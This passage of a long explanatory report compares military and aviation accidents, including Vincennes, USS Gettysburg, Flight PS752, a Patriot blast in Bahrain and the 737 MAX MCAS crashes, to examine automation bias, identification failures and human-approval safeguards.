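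Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain this. They suggested "scenario fulfillment," meaning that once the petty officer was sure he was watching an attack, his mind may have distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also offered the simpler possibility that the petty officer was calling out distances that others took for altitudes, or that he mixed up the two himself. At 12 miles the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet, so anyone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" could have thought it was diving.

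A third explanation is that the computer reused the airliner's track number. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474, and Sides had numbered it 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks and kept 4131. According to Cox, it then gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was correctly told that it was descending at 450 knots, but the number now referred to the jet instead of the airliner.

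The U.S. Department of Defense report says that no such mix-up occurred, because no two aircraft shared a number on the data link during that period. That does not rule out Cox's version, in which the number passed from one aircraft to another. The report's timeline shows number 4474 on the airliner at 06:47 and on an aircraft 110 miles away at 06:52, when an operator selected it for about five seconds. The distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner never went much above 385. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up, but the tapes show the other aircraft at 11,900 feet and do not show whether it was descending, and the system dropped its track 40 seconds later. Several of these errors may have happened together.

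The crew's memories made it harder to work out what had happened. Crew members insisted that the target had been at 7,800 feet. It did pass through that altitude as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

### The captain who had it right

USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and had a less capable radar. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, also pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft and got no reaction. Unlike the crew of Vincennes, he took this as a sign that the aircraft was not a fighter, because a fighter would probably have responded. The aircraft was also climbing steadily and emitting none of an F-14's radar signals, so Carlson judged that it was a civilian airliner, according to Cox. He did not tell the crew of Vincennes because he assumed that an Aegis cruiser had better information than he did.

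The official report records only that Carlson judged the aircraft a "non-threat" and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Two of his crew said they had identified the first aircraft as the regular airliner and had told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing this. Either way, at least two minutes before the missiles were launched, people aboard Sides had correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

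Carlson's assumption was reasonable. Vincennes did have the better radar, and its data agreed with his. He had no way of knowing that the people around Rogers were no longer reading that data. This was a case of automation bias in which an officer discounted his own correct judgment because he trusted a machine on another ship. A message from him might still have come too late or been lost on the crowded voice circuits, but otherwise it would have given Rogers a reason to have someone check the altitude.

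The people who died had no part in the fight below. Twenty-five minutes after the shootdown, the cruiser's crew still reported that they had destroyed an F-14.

### Prudent, or in a jam of his own making

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given the information he used and the time he had, about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of the threat. He found no negligence by anyone in the Navy and recommended no discipline. He held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly low over a battle. Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran.

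The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal" and sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for not checking it. Crowe thought one piece of information was unlikely to have settled the matter, and had the letter withdrawn. The order of events supports Crist's view. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held back because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. He then waited more than a minute and a half, and the main thing he learned in that time was that the aircraft was supposedly diving at him. But it was also getting closer, and that alone might have been enough to make him fire.

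Critics in the Navy cared less about those last minutes than about how the ship came to be there. Cox reports that they included captains of other ships in the area, who thought Rogers's aggressiveness had got him into trouble. After the speedboats fired a short burst near his helicopter, Rogers had chased them into Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders. The public version of the report left this out. Crowe told a press conference that the ship had been in international waters, and later admitted this was wrong. The Navy gave Rogers a medal at the end of his tour.

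If the critics are right, Rogers had so little time to decide partly because he had sought out the gunfight he was in, close to a busy airport. No display could have given him more time.

Fogarty rated the performance of Aegis itself as excellent and wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the computer alone. His technical recommendations were about getting the system's information to people. He proposed giving the large screens the option of showing altitude and making the IFF box follow whichever track an operator selected. He also wanted missile exercises in which some drones flew like airliners.

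### Gettysburg and the returning jets

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which went to the Red Sea in December 2024 to fight the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. On the evening of 21 December, Truman's aircraft struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected. A few hours later, the jets were returning to the carrier in the dark.

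The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what the jets' crews saw. The first jet, a refuelling aircraft, was on its way in to land when its two airmen saw a missile rise from Gettysburg. They assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. The pilot of the next jet saw the explosion, then a second missile, and lit the afterburners with one hand on the ejection handle. The missile burned out and passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times.

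Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles. The crew had several ways to catch the mistake, but most were failing.

The IFF system had been breaking down intermittently for weeks, sometimes showing out-of-date replies and sometimes failing to match replies to tracks. The watch team on duty did not know it was not working. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the shift was changing as the jets returned.

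The next safeguard was Link 16, a radio network that connects ships and aircraft. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that each jet on the network automatically broadcasts its identity and position. But the ship's connection had been dropping out for days, and that evening it was down for about three hours.

The radar picture was also less complete than usual. The ship had reduced its SPY-1 radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was having problems with its own radar.

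The crew had only their knowledge of the plan to go on, and they knew little. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and the Navy had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days for lack of a refuelling ship. Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning the strikes, and the watch team did not understand when the jets would return or by what route. Some of the team believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. Like the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, the jets were coming in to land, and a jet lining up on a carrier at night can look much like a missile heading for it.

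The strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to see that something was wrong, after noticing friendly symbols where there was supposed to be a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had been launched within about a minute, so only an immediate order could have protected the second crew, who narrowly escaped. But the delay left any other jets in the air at risk, because the ship was still free to fire.

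### Who was at fault, and what the Navy fixed

The investigators called the decision by Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, 2025). They found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They also thought the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. The Navy had relieved Hodges of command in January 2025.

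The Navy cleared Rogers, although his computer was right, and blamed Hodges, although his equipment was failing. The two inquiries used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information that reached him, whereas the later investigators judged Hodges by the "totality of information available". Rogers would have fared badly by that standard, since his own ship had the airliner's altitude. The later investigators also held that Hodges could have understood the equipment faults and training gaps beforehand and acted on them.

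U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, weak cohesion and a failure to speak up aboard the cruiser. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so anyone who read only the summary would take the shootdown for a purely human error. But according to The War Zone, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the surface fleet. The Navy spent more than $55 million after the shootdown to correct faults in Aegis, and in December 2025 the officer said the software repairs were still under way.

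The Navy also started 15 training initiatives and sent the report to dozens of units. It's hard to judge how much this will help, because the published version omits many of the conclusions, the names of those responsible, and any punishments. The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of four the Navy released that day, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). A senior officer said the Navy had held people accountable but felt no obligation to publish the results.

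In a later commentary, the Indian research institute CAPSS (2026) writes that Gettysburg deployed with known problems in its IFF, Link 16 and Cooperative Engagement Capability, which lets ships pool their radar data. If so, the Navy put a ship with doubtful means of recognising friendly aircraft in charge of the group's air defence. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, nearly conceded this when he signed the report, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and level of training.

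### Good data misread, bad data trusted

Two weeks after the Gettysburg shootdown, an analyst named Wills compared it with Vincennes in an interview with the American Homefront Project (2025). Wills said that what sailors see on a screen can be deceptive, and suggested that a fault aboard the jet might have kept it from identifying itself. The investigation instead found serious faults on the ship, which makes the two cases less alike than they seemed. In 1988 the Vincennes crew misread or ignored the correct altitude and civilian code in their computer, whereas the Gettysburg crew trusted a computer picture that lacked the information that would have marked the jets as friendly.

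The same advice could not have saved both aircraft. Believing the computer would probably have saved Flight 655, as Fogarty suggested, but Gettysburg's crew did something close to that. They acted on what Marine Corps Times, quoting the report, calls an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A sailor who doubted the identification and checked the screen again would still have seen "unknown". The crew needed a clear warning that the IFF was broken, so that they would stop treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

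The other remedy is for people to speak up, which the Navy calls "forceful backup". Kahn and colleagues credit the Navy with better habits against automation bias than the Army, but investigators found forceful backup lacking in 2024. When someone does speak up, someone also has to check the warning. In 1988 Carlson said nothing, but an officer a few steps from Rogers called out that the aircraft might be an airliner. Rogers acknowledged the warning and went back to the gunfight, and nobody beside him looked at the altitude.

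## Air defence over cities: Tehran in 2020, the Gulf in 2026

On 8 January 2020 a missile unit guarding Tehran shot down an airliner that had just taken off from the city's international airport, killing all 176 people aboard. On 9 March 2026 a Patriot interceptor flew low over a neighbourhood in Bahrain, and an explosion there injured 32 people. A crew defending a city has to protect people both in the air and on the ground, because airliners share the sky with its targets and whatever it fires comes down on the city.

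### Forty-three seconds over Tehran

Five days before the shootdown, an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran retaliated at about two in the morning on 8 January, firing about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting the Americans to hit back, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the stronger of Iran's two militaries, positioned mobile missile units around the capital. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Guards' aerospace force, later said that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". He also said that the air defence network had warned every unit several times that it had detected incoming cruise missiles. Those warnings were false alarms, as no American strike came that night.

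Iranian civil aviation investigators published their final report on the crash in March 2021. Three months later, a team of Canadian officials with access to classified intelligence reviewed it in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Both reports describe the weapon as a Tor-M1, a Russian vehicle with its own radars and missiles and a crew of three or four. It can hit targets up to 16 kilometres away. On its own it cannot easily distinguish an airliner from a cruise missile, so armies normally link it to a headquarters that can see civilian air traffic.

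| Tehran time | Event, according to Iranian investigators |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The unit moves 100 metres and loses its alignment |
| 06:07 | The crew switches it from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off for Kyiv |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects a target |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to a coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
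| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

A missile vehicle must be aligned with north before its screen can show where a target is. The Iranian investigators found that the crew had misaligned theirs after the move, which rotated every bearing on the screen by 105 degrees. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020), an interim report, had put the error at 107 degrees. By its figures, the airliner was southeast of the unit at a bearing of 143 degrees, climbing away from the airport, but the operator would have seen it to the southwest at 250 degrees, approaching Tehran from the direction of Iraq.

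A rotated map shows a target in the wrong direction but does not change its measured height or speed. Flight 752 was climbing, as Iran Air 655 had been in 1988, and an incoming cruise missile does not normally climb like an airliner. The Government of Canada's team thought a competent operator with a working Tor should have been able to tell an airliner from a cruise missile, although it did not know how precisely this unit displayed altitude. If the operator had orders to watch a sector facing Iraq, he may have focused on whatever appeared there and paid less attention to how it was flying.

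The airliner's transponder was working, but that may not have helped. Russian military identification equipment can send queries on a different radio band from the one civilian transponders use, and nobody outside Iran knows whether this unit had such equipment or had it switched on. The vehicle's camera might have picked up the aircraft's flashing lights, though the glow near the horizon could have hidden them. Some armies with older systems mark civilian air lanes on their screens by hand. With the map rotated, those markings could have made matters worse, because the airliner would have appeared well outside its lane.

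### An approval rule with nothing to enforce it

Iranian procedure required the operator to report a target to the coordination centre and wait for an order. If he could not reach the centre, he was not allowed to fire. According to the Iranian investigators, his message never reached the centre and does not appear in its recordings. He fired 20 seconds after trying to send it.

The rules kept a human in the loop and set a safe default, since the operator was not allowed to fire if headquarters did not reply. Evidently, though, nothing in the vehicle prevented him from launching without approval. The rules therefore depended on the restraint of the same man whose judgement they were supposed to check, when he believed a cruise missile was heading for the capital.

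Hajizadeh blamed either jamming or a clogged network for the lost message. The Government of Canada's team found no evidence of jamming. It thought it more likely that the radio network had too little capacity or that the officers at the other end had too much to deal with. Approval by radio is most likely to fail in this way when every unit is on alert and reporting at once. The team could not confirm that the operator had called at all. It also pointed out that an outage should have affected other units, and Iran has never reported that it did.

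In his first press conference, Hajizadeh said the operator had "10 seconds to decide". But according to the Iranian timeline, 43 seconds passed between detection and launch. Hajizadeh did not explain his figure, though he may have been estimating the time left after the call failed. In 43 seconds, an operator could have checked whether the target was climbing, if his display showed it, or tried the radio again.

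He also had time to reconsider after firing. Many crews launch two missiles in quick succession before checking the result, but he launched one, saw the target still flying and launched another 30 seconds after the first. The vehicle steers its missiles by radio all the way to the target, and experts told the Canadian team that he could probably have made the second one miss by cutting off its guidance. The same should have been true of the first, which was in the air for 17 seconds. The Iranian investigators attributed the crash to the first missile and could not establish what the second did. The pilots survived the first explosion and tried to control the aircraft, which turned back towards the airport before it crashed.

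### Where the official account is in dispute

For three days Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the aircraft. They blamed an engine fire and called the missile reports "psychological warfare", while bulldozers cleared the crash site. When investigators later produced a detailed account, they treated the military's conduct as outside their remit. Canada's Transportation Safety Board rejected that view. In *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, the board's chair and its director of air investigations (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021) called the misalignment explanation plausible but noted that Iran had given no evidence for it. They complained that the final report covered what had happened but not why.

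Iran and Canada disagree most sharply about whether the unit was operating between 04:54 and 06:07. Iran maintains that it was on standby. If so, flight 752 was the first departure to cross its screen after the move, and headquarters had no earlier chance to notice the misalignment. The Government of Canada's team did not believe that a crew on the highest alert would have left its radar idle for over an hour. It also doubted that driving 100 metres would misalign the unit, which is more likely to happen when the crew shuts such a vehicle down for transport on a trailer. Four airliners left on similar paths between 05:00 and 05:39. If the unit was operating and misaligned, all four would have seemed to come from Iraq, and the team concluded that the operator had very likely asked his superiors about them. In that case, the superiors missed several chances to find the misalignment.

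The Iranian version at least explains why the operator fired at this flight and not the four before it. If the Canadian version is right, someone at headquarters must have told him each time that the target was an airliner, without noticing that his bearings were wrong. That could have happened if they discussed the traffic without comparing positions. FlightGlobal notes that the investigators never said why the crew switched the unit on at 06:07, or whether it had detected the earlier flights. Flight 752 was due to leave at 05:15, but the airline delayed it to unload about two tonnes of baggage. If Iran's times are right, a flight leaving on time would have passed the unit while it was on standby.

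The two sides also blame different people. Iranian accounts focus on the operator, although military prosecutors later indicted ten people without naming them. The Canadian team thought senior officials had created the danger, but found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. It also had unconfirmed information that the operator may have been an instructor on the Tor, which would make inexperience a poor explanation.

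Canada was not neutral, since 55 of its citizens died and its government was seeking reparations. Some of the team's evidence is also secret. But Iran controls the recorders and the witnesses, so it could settle most of these questions by publishing what it has. By July 2020, Iranian investigators were assuring airlines that military measures had made a repetition "improbable", but they did not say what the measures were.

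### The explosion over Mahazza

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that hosted American forces. Before dawn on 9 March, an explosion injured 32 people, including children, and damaged about 60 homes in Mahazza, a neighbourhood on the Bahraini island of Sitra. US Central Command said that an Iranian drone had struck a residential area, and called reports of a failed Patriot a lie.

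Bahrain's government changed its account on 21 March, when a spokesperson acknowledged that a Patriot missile had been involved (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026, *Exclusive-Bahrain cites Patriot interception in March 9 Iranian drone incident*). The spokesperson said the missile had intercepted an Iranian drone in the air and prevented a "significant loss of life". The government denied that the missile had malfunctioned. It did not say who had fired the missile or why it had not mentioned the Patriot before.

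Reuters had asked about the incident after seeing an analysis by researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American-operated Patriot interceptor was passing over the neighbourhood when the explosion happened. They also believed the interceptor had caused most of the damage.

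The researchers' main evidence is a video filmed about a kilometre from a Patriot battery. Smoke from an earlier missile rises steeply, but the missile in the video flies low, tips downwards and disappears behind a building. A flash follows 1.3 seconds later. They used the positions of the camera and the launchers to work out that the missile was at most about 260 metres above sea level when it disappeared, and 1,000 to 1,700 metres short of the damaged houses. At its estimated speed of 1.1 to 1.3 kilometres a second, it would have travelled another 1,400 to 1,700 metres before the flash, which puts it roughly over the houses.

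The damage fits an explosion in the air, since it extended over several streets and satellite images showed no crater. A Shahed-136, a common Iranian attack drone, carries a 50-kilogram warhead that usually explodes on impact and would have left an obvious point of greatest destruction. The researchers found fragment holes in a house about 120 metres beyond the main damage, along the missile's line of flight. That suggests a PAC-2, an older Patriot interceptor with an 84-kilogram warhead full of metal fragments, rather than the newer PAC-3, which carries very little explosive.

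They attributed the battery to the United States because it had been on the site since at least 2009, whereas Bahrain received its first Patriots in 2024. Reuters showed the analysis to three outside experts, who found no reason to dispute the conclusion, according to Dawn's *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026). An audio specialist also confirmed that it made sense for no bang to be heard in the video, which ends 19 seconds after the flash. Sound needs more than 21 seconds to travel from Mahazza to the camera.

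None of this settles whether there was a drone. Lewis and colleagues considered it most plausible that the battery had fired two interceptors at one target and that the second had gone astray, since the two flew so differently. They considered three other explanations:

- The interceptor hit a real, low-flying drone, as Bahrain maintains.
- The crew fired at a false radar return.
- The interceptor missed and fell into the sea, and the drone exploded over the houses by itself.

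The last would take a remarkable coincidence. The researchers argued against Bahrain's version partly from the lack of drone debris, but this evidence is weaker than it seems, because neither they nor Reuters had seen any fragments of the Patriot either, and residents were afraid to talk in a country that had arrested people for posting videos of attacks. There is good evidence that a Patriot exploded over Mahazza, but much weaker evidence that it did so without hitting a drone.

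### Harm from a successful interception

If Bahrain is right, the battery identified its target correctly and hit it, and 32 people were still hurt. A PAC-2 warhead contains around 50 kilograms of explosive, by the Middlebury estimate, so the interceptor brought about as much explosive over the neighbourhood as a Shahed would have. It may also have been carrying up to 36 kilograms of unburnt fuel. A hit can set off the drone's warhead too. The fragments keep much of the interceptor's forward speed and land well past the explosion, and a missile that misses still falls to the ground. In 2007 a stray Patriot hit a farm in Qatar.

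The blast from an interception high above a city weakens before it reaches the ground. But when a drone flies just above the rooftops, the battery has to shoot low across the houses, and the explosion happens close to the people the battery is defending.

Lewis and colleagues call a deliberate shot of this kind irresponsible, because it put civilians in as much danger as the drone did. That may be too harsh, since a drone that flies into a block of flats concentrates its blast and can kill everyone nearby, while an explosion overhead spreads weaker damage over a larger area. Much depends on where the drone was going, and nobody has published its track. If it was about to hit Mahazza, shooting it down could well have saved lives. If it was heading for the oil refinery on the same island, which was attacked that night, intercepting it over Mahazza would have moved the danger from an industrial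 site to people's homes.

Commanders could decide in advance how low a Patriot may engage targets over each district, and use smaller weapons against slow drones. Warning people to take shelter would help protect them from both drones and interceptors.

### Shootdowns by pilots

A week before the Bahrain explosion, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests another missile battery, but later reports pointed to a fighter pilot. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that sources familiar with the preliminary findings told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country's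 airspace.

Officials have not confirmed this. In June, Iranian state television presented three men as fighter pilots. They claimed that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait from very low altitude, and that the confusion had led a Kuwaiti jet to shoot down the F-15s. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) still described the account of a single Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated. The Iranian claim is self-serving, but Central Command had also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft as well as drones. A raid by fighters would make the mistake easier to understand, since an F-15 looks and flies much more like another jet than like a propeller-driven drone.

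On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down off the coast of Oman, and an unmanned American boat rescued the pilot. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon 2026) reported the next day that people familiar with the initial review suspected another American fighter was responsible. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary assessment that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. It is still unclear whether anything hit the F-16, and the full investigation is continuing. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips 2026) notes that the Pentagon has avoided the words "friendly fire".

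If the reports about Kuwait are right, one pilot misidentified friendly aircraft three times, with no missile battery's automatic mode involved. As in Iraq and the Red Sea, enemy weapons were arriving while friendly jets were close by. Taking the launch decision away from a computer therefore does not eliminate misidentification. The case does not show that people are worse than computers at identifying aircraft, because fighter pilots also rely on radar and electronic identification, and investigators have not said what the cockpit displays showed. Nor does anyone know how often pilots and batteries correctly held fire on friendly aircraft, so their error rates cannot be compared.

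All seven airmen survived because they had ejection seats. Airliners have no ejection seats, which is a strong reason to keep them away from air defences.

### Closing the airspace

Closing the airspace prevents false alarms by keeping out the harmless aircraft that could trigger them. It would have protected flight 752 even with the unit misaligned, the radio down and the operator convinced he was under attack. Officials had about four hours to close it, between the missile launches at two o'clock and the flight's departure.

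According to the final report, Iran's military rated the risk of misidentification as "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border, "high" on four routes in the west of the country and "low" for departures from Tehran. From about 05:15, controllers emptied the western routes. The only precaution at Tehran was that the military had to approve each departure. It had approved flight 752 by 05:55, 17 minutes before take-off, but nobody has shown that this information reached the missile unit. The assessment treated nearness to Iraq as the main source of risk, even though the Guards had put missile crews on high alert close to the capital's airport.

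Why the airspace stayed open is still uncertain. Hajizadeh said his units had asked for a closure, but the Government of Canada's team found nothing to support that. In a recorded conversation, the head of the Iranian investigation said closing the airspace could have warned the Americans of the attack on their bases. That could explain why it stayed open before two o'clock, but not why flights continued afterwards. Iranian officials had in any case warned Iraq hours earlier, expecting the Americans to hear of it. The Canadian team could not confirm theories that Iran was protecting its currency or using airliners as a shield.

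Foreign authorities and airlines could also have acted. At 03:40 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred American airlines from Iranian airspace because of possible "miscalculation or misidentification". Ukraine was not on the FAA's distribution list. Iran published no warning until after the crash. Eight airliners left Tehran between the missile launches and the departure of flight 752, and no airline with a departure that day had restricted its flights because of the risk.

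Closing airspace strands passengers and reduces income, and it cannot be done instantly. Fifteen airliners landed at Tehran between the missile launches and flight 752's take-off, and some must already have been on their way when the missiles were launched. More seriously, the government with the power to close the airspace may have military or commercial reasons to keep it open. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, the Dutch Safety Board warned that states in conflict "will not implement restrictions for their airspace on their own initiative", as Fox and Van Themsche recall. International rules do not specify when a state must close its airspace. Canada has since promoted the Safer Skies initiative, which aims to improve how governments and airlines share warnings about conflict zones, so that an airline need not depend on the country it is flying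 to.

Closing the airspace to airliners would not have helped the F-15 crews, who had to be there, or the families in Mahazza. It could also make a missile crew quicker to fire. Like the sailors on USS Gettysburg who thought their own jets had all landed, a crew that believes the sky is closed could mistake an airliner for a missile if the pilots never received the closure notice. Controllers therefore have to tell the batteries about every flight still coming in.

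## Automatic protection in aircraft: one system that crashed airliners and one that saves pilots

Some aircraft have protective software that moves the controls without the pilot's approval. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) wrongly pushed the nose down on two airliners, which crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. On the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the jet up when it is about to hit the ground, and has saved a dozen pilots. Neither system needs approval to act, so another difference in their design must explain why one killed people and the other saved them.

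### What MCAS was for

A wing stalls, or loses lift, if it meets the air at too steep an angle. A 737 measures this angle, called the angle of attack, with a small vane on each side of the nose. The MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, the engines made the control column lighter to pull than US rules allow, according to the FAA (2020), so Boeing added MCAS to make it heavier.

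MCAS activated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each command could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full command took about nine seconds. Pilots could move the stabiliser back (called trimming) with electric switches on the control wheel.

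In the original design, a single vane could set MCAS off. If the pilot trimmed the nose up and the vane's reading was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds later from the stabiliser's new position. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each command, and nothing limited the total. If a crew undid only two degrees of each full command, the stabiliser would end up another half a degree nose-down each time. Eventually, even pulling the control column all the way back could not raise the nose.

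### Lion Air flight 610

A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated one of the vanes on the Lion Air jet so that it read about 20 degrees too high, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). An installation test should have caught the error, but Indonesian investigators could not confirm that mechanics had done the test properly.

The day before the crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, they trimmed against MCAS several times before noticing that the stabiliser was moving by itself. The captain cut power to its motor with two cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew finished the flight by turning a trim wheel by hand. Afterwards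 the captain told an engineer about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but the NTSB does not list the runaway stabiliser among the faults he reported.

On 29 October 2018 a new crew took off from Jakarta. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight, falsely warning of a stall. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it up, and MCAS pushed it down again. They lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating, but then raised them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots did not fully undo the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

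The FAA concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could handle it using existing procedures. This was a generous conclusion, since the later flight had crashed and killed everyone aboard. On 7 November the agency ordered airlines to adopt a revised checklist and told Boeing to work on the software, while the aircraft stayed in service.

### The pilots Boeing had assumed

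Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more, according to ThePrint. In those four seconds, MCAS could move the stabiliser only about 1.1 degrees. The crew of flight 610 took up to eight seconds to begin trimming, which gave MCAS time to move it about 2.2 degrees. The crew the day before took three minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was happening and switch MCAS off.

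Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but the tests moved the stabiliser directly and left out the faulty vane that would have caused the movement. The pilots therefore had no shaking column and no airspeed or altitude warnings to distract them, which made their problem much simpler than the one the Lion Air crews faced. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests covered MCAS at its full authority, but Indonesian investigators, whose findings AirInsight reproduces, concluded that the tests had never let the stabiliser travel the full 2.5 degrees.

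Because Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly, it rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two categories below "catastrophic", which meant the design had to meet less demanding safety requirements.

The crew of flight 610 were also supposed to be the safeguard against a fault in MCAS, a system they had never heard of. Boeing had not advised airlines to teach pilots that it existed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. An alert that the two vanes disagreed was supposed to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional gauge.

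### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

FlightGlobal reports that after the Lion Air crash, Boeing insisted pilots could stop MCAS with the established procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian crew flipped the cutout switches, the main step in that procedure, and still crashed. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives a second-by-second account of the flight.

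Just after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The captain's column began to shake. MCAS first activated at 05:40:00, once the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected. After nine seconds, the captain was pulling with about 90 pounds of force. MCAS activated again at 05:40:22. The first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the crew used them at about 05:40:38.

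The Ethiopian crew cut power to the stabiliser trim 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, much sooner than the Lion Air crew that had landed safely. But the Lion Air pilots had used their own trim to counter each MCAS command before they cut the power. The Ethiopian crew cut it while the stabiliser was still well out of position, and the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The first officer tried the hand wheel for about five seconds and said that it was not working.

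The pilots pulled with an average force of 94 pounds while the power was off, which was about two and a half minutes. They appear to have turned it back on a little over a minute after the first officer gave up on the hand wheel, because the recorder then shows two brief electric trim inputs. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The recording ended 23 seconds after that, and all 157 people aboard died.

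The investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. The Ethiopian report gives the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" from MCAS, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The French agency BEA, which took part in the investigation, also lists inappropriate crew actions. The NTSB (2023) complained that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance.

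The strongest criticism is about speed. The engines stayed near take-off power, and an overspeed warning sounded for more than two minutes. AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* explains that the excessive speed made the aircraft extremely difficult to control by hand. The pilots mentioned the speed aloud but did not reduce power enough to bring it down.

The faulty vane also contributed to that. It corrupted the captain's airspeed display and stopped the automatic throttle from receiving valid commands, without any explicit alert. The captain was also pulling hard on the column and hearing false warnings. The crew probably could have saved the aircraft by slowing down, or by trimming for longer once the power was back on. But a safety analysis that relied on them to do so under those conditions was poor.

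The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash spread responsibility more widely. According to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019), it found that design and certification shortcomings, maintenance problems and pilot errors all contributed.

### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash. It allowed the plane to fly again in November 2020 on the condition that the following changes were made.

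| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
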